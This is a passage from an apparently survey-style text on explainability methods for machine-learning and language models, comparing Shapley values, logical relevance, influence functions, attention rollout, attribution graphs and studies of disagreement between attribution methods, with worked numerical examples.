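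The third premise can be checked by arithmetic. Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The output is 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and 0 otherwise. The tree works like an alarm that goes off when it is armed (x1 = 0) and exactly one of three sensors fires. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the alarm is armed, no sensor fires and the output is 0.

The only minimal sufficient set is {x2, x3, x4}. If no sensor fires, the alarm stays silent whether or not it is armed, so x1 is irrelevant. But the Shapley values are 0.1719 for x1 and −0.1198 for each of the sensors.

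As their value function, Marques-Silva and Huang use the average output when every unknown feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The score for x1 then comes from these steps:

- If nothing else is known, learning that the alarm is armed raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. This step has a weight of 1/4.
- If one or two sensors are known to be silent, it raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. There are six such sets of sensors, each with a weight of 1/12.
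- If all three sensors are known to be silent, it changes nothing.

The total is 3/64 + 6/48 = 11/64, or 0.1719. The four scores add up to −3/16, the actual output (0) minus the average output (3/16), so the division is complete in the sense discussed earlier.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject the explanation that x1's positive score is evidence against the prediction of 0. They argue that x1 plays no part in making the output 0 or in changing it. That is true of the minimal sets, but the positive sign still means that an armed alarm is more likely to go off than one whose state is unknown.

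### How often the rankings conflict

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features except the two constant ones. That makes 65,534 functions with 16 inputs each, or 1,048,544 cases. They ranked the features by absolute Shapley value.

| What happens | Share of functions where it happens at least once | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a Shapley value other than 0 | 99.67% | 74.6% |
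| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0 | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% | 0.16% |

A function counts towards the 61.72% if the ranking goes wrong for just one of its 16 inputs, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. The rarest type of problem is more worrying. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, which nobody would train a model to compute, so the percentages provide little evidence about classifiers in use. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, later proved that functions with these problems exist for any number of features above two or three. The problems are therefore not limited to tiny examples, though they may still be rare in practice.

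Classifiers that other people had published provide better evidence. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found that a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis had an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible inputs (19.7%). The same happened for 82 of 486 inputs (16.9%) in a textbook tree that judges whether a watermelon is ripe, and for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs they tried in five larger decision diagrams built from public datasets.

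In one case, the tree diagnoses the disease in a patient who has no petechiae (small red spots on the skin). The patient's age and place of residence together guarantee the diagnosis, and so do age and the absence of vomiting. The missing spots are therefore irrelevant, but their Shapley value of −0.1428 is larger in magnitude than the 0.0449 that residence and vomiting each get. As with the alarm, the missing symptom makes the diagnosis less likely on average, but the tree reaches it anyway. The spots matter to a doctor who wants to know which findings counted against the diagnosis, but not to one who wants to know what it rests on.

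### Whether the two notions answer the same question

One criticism of Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier reports is that Shapley values and logical relevance may be "different and unrelated measures of feature importance". They reply that a feature can be decisive for a prediction and still get a Shapley value of 0, while features with no part in any explanation can get the largest scores. They say they would be mystified if such scores had any meaning that did not mislead people.

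The alarm example suggests that Shapley values do have an interpretation. A Shapley value gives a feature's average effect on the expected output as more of the input becomes known, and arming the alarm has such an effect. The score of 0.1719 measures that effect, so a reader who takes it to mean "the alarm was silent because it was armed" will be misled.

The dispute is about what "influence" means in the first premise. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a feature's Shapley value is 0 if changing the feature never changes the output for any input, unless the value function is conditional. Feature x1 does change the output when one sensor fires, so its score of 0.1719 is consistent with the theory. In the second premise, "no influence" means no influence on this one prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva are right that Štrumbelj and Kononenko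 never defined the word, and that readers are likely to give it the everyday sense. Their argument is convincing against that reading of Shapley values, but not against Shapley values as a way to divide up the difference between the output and its average.

Another criticism is that the result depends on the value function and on how likely each input is. The "delightful" example showed the effect of the value function, and *Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about scores of zero. If we change only how often the alarm is armed, from half the time to nine times out of ten, the Shapley value of x1 falls to 0.034 and that of each sensor becomes −0.124. The irrelevant feature now ranks last, although the classifier and its minimal sufficient sets haven't changed.

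A different value function doesn't always help, though. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a function of two features whose output is 1 if x1 is 1, and 2·x2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output of 1, but with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. The value for x1 is 0 because changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when x2 is 0 and lowers it from 2 to 1 when x2 is 1, and the two effects cancel.

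The same kind of cancellation occurs in *Explainability is Not a Game*, the version of the argument published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. An imaginary college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The prediction is 1 for every honours student. For the others it is 0, except that arts students get 7 if they come from an urban household and 4 if they don't. For an honours science student from an urban household, only honours status is relevant to the prediction of 1, but its Shapley value is 0, while the urban household gets 0.083 and the field of study gets −0.5 (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*).

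Honours status raises the prediction among science students but lowers it when the field of study is unknown, because the averages then include arts students with 4 or 7 activities. The two effects cancel exactly because of the numbers 4 and 7, which are predictions for other people. The result makes sense as a comparison of the student with the average, but it is a strange answer to the question of why the prediction was 1.

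### Corrected scores

In their 2023 report, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. By 2024, Létoffé and colleagues blamed only the value function and kept Shapley's rule, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend.

Their first remedy replaces the average output in the value function with the probability that the prediction stays the same when only some features are known. For the honours student, the scores become 0.5, 0 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues built this into the SHAP tool and tried it on six small decision trees. The ordinary tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified tool never did. But for a classifier with two classes, the change can at most reverse the signs, so x1 would still have the largest score in the alarm example.

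The other remedy brings in the logical definition directly:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature's score is then the share of all feature orders in which adding it completes a sufficient set. Political scientists use the same calculation to measure a committee member's power, counting the orders in which that member's vote completes a majority. Létoffé and colleagues proved that the score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. This holds because a feature can complete a sufficient set only if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

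| Example | Usual Shapley values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm: x1 and the three sensors | 0.172, −0.120, −0.120, −0.120 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Honours status, household, field of study | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "superb", "brilliant", "enjoyable" (class, zero baseline) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The corrected scores combine a yes-or-no notion of relevance with degrees, but they divide up credit for guaranteeing the output rather than the output itself. They always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they can't show that the missing petechiae counted against the diagnosis. They also don't measure how far a numerical output moves, although the user may set a threshold for which changes count.

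These scores are also hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues proved that the task is NP-hard even for a family of circuits whose usual Shapley values are easy to calculate, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *The Explanation Game* (2025) offers a way to estimate the scores for any model where one can decide whether a given set of features is sufficient. The work continued with the overview by Létoffé and colleagues and a conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (both 2026).

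For language models, the bigger obstacle is probably deciding whether a set of tokens is sufficient. The three-word example has only eight possible reviews to check. In real text, any token in the vocabulary could fill each of the other positions, and a set is sufficient only if no combination changes the prediction. "Superb" no longer guarantees a positive label if the word before it could be "hardly". Minimal sufficient sets would then tend to include most of the text, and almost every token would be relevant. One could allow only natural sentences as alternatives, but which tokens count as relevant would then depend on how "natural" is defined, much as a removal effect depends on the baseline.

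### Relevance to the task and use by the model

Logical relevance and attribution scores describe a model. People often also use them to learn about the task, for example to find out which symptoms indicate a disease. Their conclusions about the task can be wrong even if a score describes the model perfectly.

Suppose a model estimates the quality of a film from a reviewer's rating and from how generous the reviewer usually is. If the rating is quality plus generosity, the best estimate is the rating minus the generosity. With a rating of 8 and a generosity of 2, the estimate is 6. Setting generosity to 0 would change it to 8, so the model uses this input. But generosity alone can't be used to predict a film's quality, because generous reviewers watch the same mix of good and bad films as other reviewers. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It is independent of the target,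 but it helps the model remove noise from another input that does depend on the target.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trace this problem through earlier work by Haufe and others (2014), who pointed out that the best possible model must use suppressors if they are available. Wilming and others (2022) therefore required a feature to be statistically associated with the target before calling it important. Popular attribution methods regularly violate this condition by giving suppressors high scores.

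Whether scoring a suppressor as important is an error depends on what the score is for. A researcher looking for signs of a disease would be wrong to report a suppressor as one, but a developer who removed it because it has no association with the disease would make the model worse. The condition is also stricter than Kohavi and John's definition, under which the reviewer's generosity is strongly relevant because it is informative once the rating is known. Taken literally, the condition would mean that neither feature of an exclusive-or is important, including "not" in "not bad". It is therefore a useful warning for people who want to draw conclusions about the world, but a poor general definition of importance.

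Attribution methods may also highlight a feature that is neither informative about the task nor especially important to the model. Clark and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and found that five attribution methods highlighted a visible watermark whether or not it had been linked to the class in training. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores for that area, while its link to the class in training explained at most 3%. The figures may differ for text, but in these images a bright watermark in a heat map was weak evidence that the model had learned to rely on it.

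## Influence of input tokens, training examples and internal paths

Researchers speak of the "influence" of a token in the prompt, of an example in the training data and of a path inside the model. ELIA, a web application described in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), uses the word in all three senses. A heat map shows the influence of prompt tokens on the generated text. A feature named "Influence Tracing" finds training documents that resemble the prompt, but doesn't measure whether they shaped the answer. In a diagram of the model's internal steps, thicker lines stand for more influence. Eidt and Feldhus built the tool for non-specialists, who could easily think the three displays measure the same thing.

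### Redrawing an input at random

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, wanted to know how much an automated decision depends on each piece of information about a person. Their measure, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), is the effect of an intervention:

influence of input i = Q(actual inputs) − Q(inputs with i redrawn at random)

Q is the "quantity of interest", such as one applicant's chance of approval or the approval rate of a group. The new value of input i comes from that input's distribution in the population, independently of everything else about the person.

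In one example, a moving company uses a classifier to help with hiring. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with each other and with the decisions, so correlations can't show which of them the classifier uses. An analyst finds that it approves 20% of women. Replacing every woman's gender with a random value leaves the number of approvals unchanged, while replacing her lifting ability with a random value raises it by 20%. The classifier therefore relies on lifting ability. This matters legally because a company may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

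The score depends heavily on Q. Suppose each word of the three-word example appears in half of all reviews, independently of the others. If Q is the score f of the review with all three words, the influences of "superb", "brilliant" and "enjoyable" are 0, 0 and 0.25. These are half the removal effects, because a redrawn word is still present half the time. Datta and colleagues also propose measuring how often redrawing an input would change the class, averaged over all cases. The influences are then 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which reverses the ranking. They call this average the "importance" of an input, so in their paper importance is a special case of influence.

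QII is a family of measures. To deal with redundant inputs, Datta and colleagues redraw several at once. Redrawing "superb" and "brilliant" together lowers the average f by 0.25, although redrawing either alone does not change it. Other QII measures average an input's added effect over many sets of other inputs, for instance with the Shapley value.

### The influence of a training example

The words in the three-word scorer have influence in Datta and colleagues' sense, but the scorer has no training examples whose influence we could measure, because its formula was written by hand. For models that learn from data, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training set.

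The direct way to find out is to remove the example and train the model again, which is far too slow to do for every example. Koh and Liang instead used influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates the result from the finished model:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z_test is the case under study, and L is the model's loss. The gradients ∇L show how the loss changes with each model parameter, whereas saliency methods take gradients with respect to the input. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

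The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Giving z slightly more weight in training pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z.
2. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns this push into an actual shift. The shift is large in directions where the other examples offer little resistance.
3. Multiplying by the gradient for z_test shows how the shift changes the loss on the case under study.

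Removing one of n examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n, so it changes the test loss by about −I/n.

For example, suppose a model always predicts the value of its single parameter, which training sets to the average of ten numbers. The average is 3, and one of the numbers is 12. Removing the 12 lowers the prediction to an estimated 2.1, and retraining without it gives exactly 2. This removal would make the prediction worse for a test case with a true value of 5 and better for one with a true value of 1. A training example's influence is therefore specific to a test case, much as a token's attribution score is specific to a target.

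The theory behind influence scores assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Koh and Liang found that the scores closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets these conditions. Large neural networks do not meet them, so their influence scores need to be checked separately.

### Influence functions beside heat maps

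In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) did such a check for BERT and then compared influence scores with saliency maps. They used sentiment analysis and natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They reversed the sign of Koh and Liang's score, so a positive score means the training example supports the prediction.

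Removing the 10% of training examples with the highest scores and retraining the model lowered its confidence by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and raised it by 0.1% for inference. The scores could therefore identify groups of examples that affected the model's confidence.

For the saliency maps, Han and colleagues used gradient × input. They removed one token from each test text, recomputed the influence scores, and checked how many of the top 0.1% of training examples stayed on the list:

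| Token removed from the test text | Sentiment | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the most positive saliency | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| The one with the median saliency | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| The one with the most negative saliency | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Han and colleagues expected the most positive token to make the biggest difference, since the model relies on it most. This was true for sentiment analysis, but for inference the most negative token changed the list more. In another test, training examples that contained the most positive token had more influence than others in sentiment analysis and less in inference. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of explanation are consistent for sentiment but can tell "very different stories" for inference.

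In one example, the model correctly decided that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training examples that most supported this prediction had nothing to do with managers or secretaries. In one, the premise and the hypothesis were the same sentence. In another, the premise was "Inverse price caps" and the hypothesis was "Inward caps on price". In these examples, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, which suggests that the model relies on word overlap. A heat map can't show this directly, because overlap is a relation between two sentences and not a property of any one word.

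The disagreement does not show that either method is wrong, because one score concerns how the model uses a word and the other concerns the training examples from which it learned that use. The samples were also small, with 50 texts for sentiment and 30 sentence pairs for inference.

Methods for scoring training examples also disagree with each other. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared gradient-based methods with simple searches for similar training examples, and describe both as measuring "importance". The rankings were only modestly correlated. But when they removed each method's top 500 examples and retrained a sentiment classifier, the probability of the original prediction fell by 0.53 with influence functions and by 0.54 with one of the similarity searches. For language inference, the drops were 0.41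 and 0.27. Two quite different lists can therefore both contain examples that matter as a group. Pezeshkpour and colleagues caution, however, that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence.

### Influential tokens in the training data

Koh and Liang also showed how to estimate the effect of changing part of a training example, such as a word in a training text. An "influential token" may therefore be in a document that the user has never seen.

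Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, computed influence scores for such tokens. They trained a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. Since the facts appear nowhere else, the researchers knew which documents the model had learned them from. They then asked about a fact in a new format and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents it was learned from.

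Most methods did poorly, and the token scores showed one reason why. The standard calculation averages over all the tokens in a document, but the evidence for a fact usually lies in a few of them. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Once the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, this factor cuts the contribution of the token that states the fact by 99%.

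Yu and colleagues therefore switched to a loss without the factor and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and many misleading documents, a simple gradient method originally found 1% of the right documents. The new loss alone raised this to 35%, token selection alone to 30%, and both together to 100%. This is strong evidence that the scores identify the right places in the training texts, at least for facts this clear-cut. The scores still don't measure removal effects, because the model's internal state at one token also carries information from the tokens before it.

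If someone asks such a model what the function returns, a heat map of the prompt would probably highlight the function's name in the question. Yu and colleagues' method highlights tokens in a training document that helped teach the model the answer. Both lists could be labelled "most influential tokens" even if they have no words in common.

### Attention as an explanation

The remaining uses of "influence" concern what happens between input and output. Attention weights are the simplest candidate measure because the model already computes them. They also look like shares of influence, since each attention head gives every position a set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

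Bastings and Filippova recount the debate about whether attention weights explain predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based scores, and that completely different weights could often lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith changed the weights and found that the weights often failed to identify what mattered most to the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation in general, and proposed four tests for when it can be one. A year later, Pruthi and others trained models to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them.

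Much of this evidence comes from small classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Random attention weights hardly affect such classifiers, but a translation system gets much worse if its attention weights are uniform. The results may therefore not carry over to models that depend more on attention.

Bastings and Filippova's own argument doesn't depend on the type of model. An attention weight describes one step of the computation, and the vectors it combines may already contain information from several words. If the vector at "film" contains most of the model's information about "superb", a high weight on "film" may reflect the influence of "superb". Saliency methods typically cover the whole path from the input embeddings to the target. Anyone who wants to know which words mattered for a prediction therefore has little reason to prefer attention weights, although they remain useful for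 studying what attention itself does.

### Attention rollout and GUIDE's "Influence"

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to recover the whole path from the attention weights alone. Their method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights of all the layers:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

rollout = A(last layer) · … · A(second layer) · A(first layer)

W is the matrix of attention weights in one layer, averaged over the heads. The identity matrix I is included because each layer adds its result to what a position already contained. The two factors of 0.5 reflect the assumption that the old and new content contribute equally. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the product as a sum over paths and calls the resulting scores "input relevance".

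Take the text "superb film" and a model with two layers, in which "superb" attends only to itself. The position of "film" gives "superb" a weight of 0.6 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. After halving, these are 0.3 and 0.1. Information from "superb" can reach the final vector at "film" in two ways:

- It moves to "film" in the first layer and stays there in the second: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
- It stays at "superb" in the first layer and moves in the second: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

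The rollout score of "superb" is 0.37, almost twice the weight of 0.2 in the last layer.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with removal effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout. With gradients as the standard, the improvement was smaller, from 0.46 to 0.54. For a DistilBERT sentiment model, the improvement was negligible (0.09 to 0.13). Rollout therefore helps in some models, but it can't replace a measure of the effect on the output. Its scores also don't depend on the target, so "superb" gets the same score whether the question is why a review was positive or why it wasn't negative.

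Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout favours early tokens in models where each position sees only what came before, which includes most text generators. Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to What Matters*, found a further problem in such models. The vector at a position is typically about 100 times as long as the update that an attention layer adds to it, so counting both equally greatly overstates how much each layer changes. Their measure, which they call Influence, weights the two by length:

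I(new vector) = [ ‖E‖ · I(E) + ‖U‖ · I(U) ] / ( ‖E‖ + ‖U‖ )

E is the vector before the attention layer, U is the update, and ‖ ‖ means length. The calculation starts by assigning 1 to the tokens of interest, such as an instruction, and 0 to all others. It then applies the formula at every layer, where I(U) is an average over the positions that supply the update. In the small example, if E is 100 times as long as U and the attention weights determine I(U), the score of "superb" drops from 0.37 to about 0.008.

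Silva and colleagues needed the Influence measure for GUIDE, a tool that lets users mark an important instruction in a prompt. GUIDE adds a fixed amount to the marked tokens' attention logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes its attention weights. Influence helps to choose the amount, for instance by matching the effect of writing the instruction in capitals. In tests with Mistral-7B, the model became less likely to follow an instruction as the text got longer, and the instruction's Influence also fell, while its rollout score rose.

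This makes Influence the better guide to whether a model will follow an instruction, but it is weak evidence that Influence measures the instruction's effect, since any score that falls with the length of the text would pass the same test. Instructions with similar Influence scores can also differ in effect. Silva and colleagues report that an instruction marked with GUIDE usually affects the output more than one in capitals with a similar score.

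### Attribution graphs inside a model

Rollout follows attention and ignores what the model computes within each position. The method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes these computations too. It replaces the parts of the model that process each position separately with a trained substitute made of "features", units that tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a certain word or topic.

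For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens, and error terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. The weight of an edge is the direct effect of one node on another: the activity of the source times the strength of the connection. To find the influence of a node along indirect routes as well, they make all the weights positive, scale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1, and add up paths of every length:

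B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A is the matrix of scaled weights. A² covers all two-step paths, A³ all three-step paths, and so on. The method's standard procedure takes absolute values, so a feature that works against the output can have as much influence as one that supports it.

In one example, a model completed the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letters, and from there to the output.

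Ameisen and colleagues checked their influence scores by switching off features one at a time. Over 20 prompts, the scores for one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of switching the feature off. The graphs are a fairly good guide to what happens in the model, but Ameisen and colleagues treat them as hypotheses to be tested, because the replacement model may work differently from the original.

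The method's main limitation is that it holds the attention weights fixed. For example, a model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. CP-LRP has the same limitation because it also holds the attention weights fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of the attention weights to the graphs. Outside researchers can also draw graphs for popular models with public weights, using software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

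### Influence along a chain of generated text

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses almost the same mathematics for a different kind of graph. In its method, CAGE, the nodes are the sentences of the prompt and of the model's answer. CAGE aims to explain answers that the model reached by writing out intermediate steps. Earlier methods scored the prompt separately for each generated sentence and added up the results, which leaves out what the prompt contributed through the intermediate steps.

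CAGE works with any attribution method and has four steps:

1. Score all earlier sentences, both prompt and generated, for each generated sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Scale the scores for each generated sentence so that they sum to 1, and put them in a table A.
4. Compute Y = A(I − A)⁻¹, which again adds up paths of every length, and read off the scores of the prompt sentences.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P1 and P2, and the model writes an intermediate step before its final answer. The attribution scores for the intermediate step are 0.8 for P1 and 0.2 for P2. The scores for the final answer are 0.1 for P1, 0.3 for P2 and 0.6 for the intermediate step. If only direct scores count, P2 is three times as influential as P1. CAGE also counts influence through the intermediate step, so P1 scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and P2 scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, which makes P1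 more influential than P2.

The paper tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the deletion tests, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring prompt sentences one after another and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better than direct scores in all 40 comparisons on maths problems and in all 40 on two other datasets with the larger models. The improvements averaged 16% and 11% respectively, but ranged from tiny to substantial. For maths problems on Qwen 3 4B, the area under the curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.238 to 0.184 with single-sentence replacement, but only from 0.310 to 0.297 with Integrated Gradients.

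The average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% reported in the abstract come from another test, in which the researchers added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and checked whether each original sentence received a fair share of the score. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This test relies on the assumption that the model used every original sentence about equally, so it partly measures how a good solver should reason. Deletion tests have their own problems, but CAGE's consistent wins make it likely that indirect influence is worth counting.

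Because the third step scales the scores to sum to 1, a sentence that the model copied from the prompt and one that it largely made up can look equally well grounded. The method also drops negative scores, so it counts a prompt sentence that made the answer less likely as having no influence. The paper defends both choices by arguing that signed scores become unstable along long chains, and it describes CAGE as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation.

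### Causing an answer and supporting it

In another example from the CAGE paper, a model had to list three of five facts and chose the second, third and fifth. When the researchers used CAGE to explain the last two items, it also gave the second fact a score. The researchers think the model was keeping track of what it had already listed. If so, the second fact influenced the later items without being evidence for them.

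In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) complain that "attribution" is overloaded, because one research community uses it for finding sources that back up an answer and another for finding training data that produced it. They call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

| | Contributive attribution | Corroborative attribution |
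|---|---|---|
| Question | Would the result differ if the model had trained without this source? | Does this source back up the answer? |
| Possible sources | Training data | Any document |
| Would another model with the same answer have the same sources? | Not necessarily | Yes |

Worledge and colleagues use the running example of the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" with the answer "3,475 kilometers". A source corroborates the answer if it contains the same words, paraphrases the claim or implies it, depending on how strict the definition is. For contributive attribution, researchers usually measure the change in the model's loss, as Koh and Liang do, but Worledge and colleagues suggest looking at the change in meaning instead. By that measure, a source contributed if the model would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers" without it, but not if the model would have answered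 "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim.

An encyclopedia article published after the model's training can confirm the diameter but can't have caused the answer. Training texts can also influence an answer without having anything to do with its content. This difference between support and influence also affects which search methods work. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) compared their influence method with BM25, which searches for matching words. They trained a small model further on the examples each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of a generated text changed. With a model trained on Wikipedia, the top example from BM25 changed the probability by 159%, and the top example from their own method by 134%. With a model trained on novels and other books, where style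 matters more than facts, the top 20 examples from their method changed it by 471%, and those from BM25 by 104%. No passage can confirm a style as an article confirms a fact, so a search for supporting text misses much of the influence.

Support and contribution also differ when sources are redundant. If two training documents state the moon's diameter, the model may give the same answer when only one of them is removed. Each document then fully supports the answer, but neither counts as contributing to it when sources are removed one at a time, just as "superb" and "brilliant" each have a removal effect of 0.

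## What studies of disagreement between methods measure

Many studies run several attribution methods on the same model and texts and report how similar the scores are. Low agreement looks like bad news, since it seems to mean that most of the methods are wrong. But exact scores can disagree completely. For the review with all three words, single removals put "enjoyable" above "superb" and "brilliant", while Shapley values for the class put it below them. Researchers often compare such rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

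τ = (pairs of tokens in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Every pair of words is in opposite order in the two lists, except "superb" and "brilliant", which tie in both. The correlation is therefore −1, although neither method is wrong.

Two lists of scores can differ for at least four reasons. The table starts from the exact Shapley values for f and changes one thing at a time:

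| What changes | Example | "superb" | "brilliant" | "enjoyable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The quantity | Removal effects | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A setting | Baseline that already contains "brilliant" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The accuracy of the estimate | Four random orders, three of them with "superb" before "brilliant" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The trained model | A scorer that computes x1 + 0.5·x3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

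The last row assumes that reviewers always use "superb" and "brilliant" together or not at all. Training could then produce x1 + 0.5·x3 as easily as the original formula, because the two formulas give identical scores to each review in the data. Only the row with the random orders contains errors. A single study usually compares methods on the same trained model, so retraining matters mainly when two studies reach different results.

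### Rank correlations on text classifiers

Most studies of agreement between attribution methods on text date from 2020 to 2024 and use small classifiers, so their figures describe an earlier generation of models. Many respond to Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights correlate weakly with other attribution scores. Later papers presented a higher correlation as evidence that their changes had made attention more faithful. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) asked whether the established methods agree with one another well enough to serve as a standard.

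They tested LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP: Grad-SHAP, which builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. One of their models was DistilBERT, a small transformer. The other was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. For attention, they used rollout scores in DistilBERT and raw weights in the BiLSTM. They trained each model three times on each of five datasets, explained 500 test texts per run and averaged Kendall's correlation over the texts. The table shows some of the results for sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and for sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one implies the other (MNLI):

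| Methods compared | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SST-2 | DistilBERT, MNLI | BiLSTM, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
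| Integrated Gradients and attention | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Apart from the two closely related pairs in the first two rows, no pair of methods had an average correlation above 0.29 on any dataset with DistilBERT. Attention correlated weakly with all the other methods, but so did most of the methods used to evaluate it.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both divide up the difference between the output and the baseline output, and Neely and colleagues used a padding token as the baseline wherever a method needed one. The two methods were therefore nominally dividing the same quantity with the same baseline, yet on SST-2 the correlation between their scores was 0.87 in the BiLSTM and 0.05 in DistilBERT. Much of the disagreement in DistilBERT must come from how the methods divide that quantity in a transformer. DeepLIFT's difficulty with products of two signals may be part of the explanation,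 but BiLSTMs multiply signals too. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP show the same pattern, although both are meant to approximate Shapley values.

Two heat maps can look similar even when their correlation is low. For one film-review sentence, Neely and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.01 across all methods, although almost every heat map highlighted the word "technically". Kendall's formula gives every pair of tokens the same weight, even when neither token matters much. A sentence of 20 tokens has 190 pairs. If two methods agree on the top token and order the other 19 at random, they agree on all 19 pairs that include the top token and, on average, on half of the other 171, which gives an average correlation of 0.10. Many of the DistilBERT results are near this level, so the methods may still agree on the one word a reader would notice.

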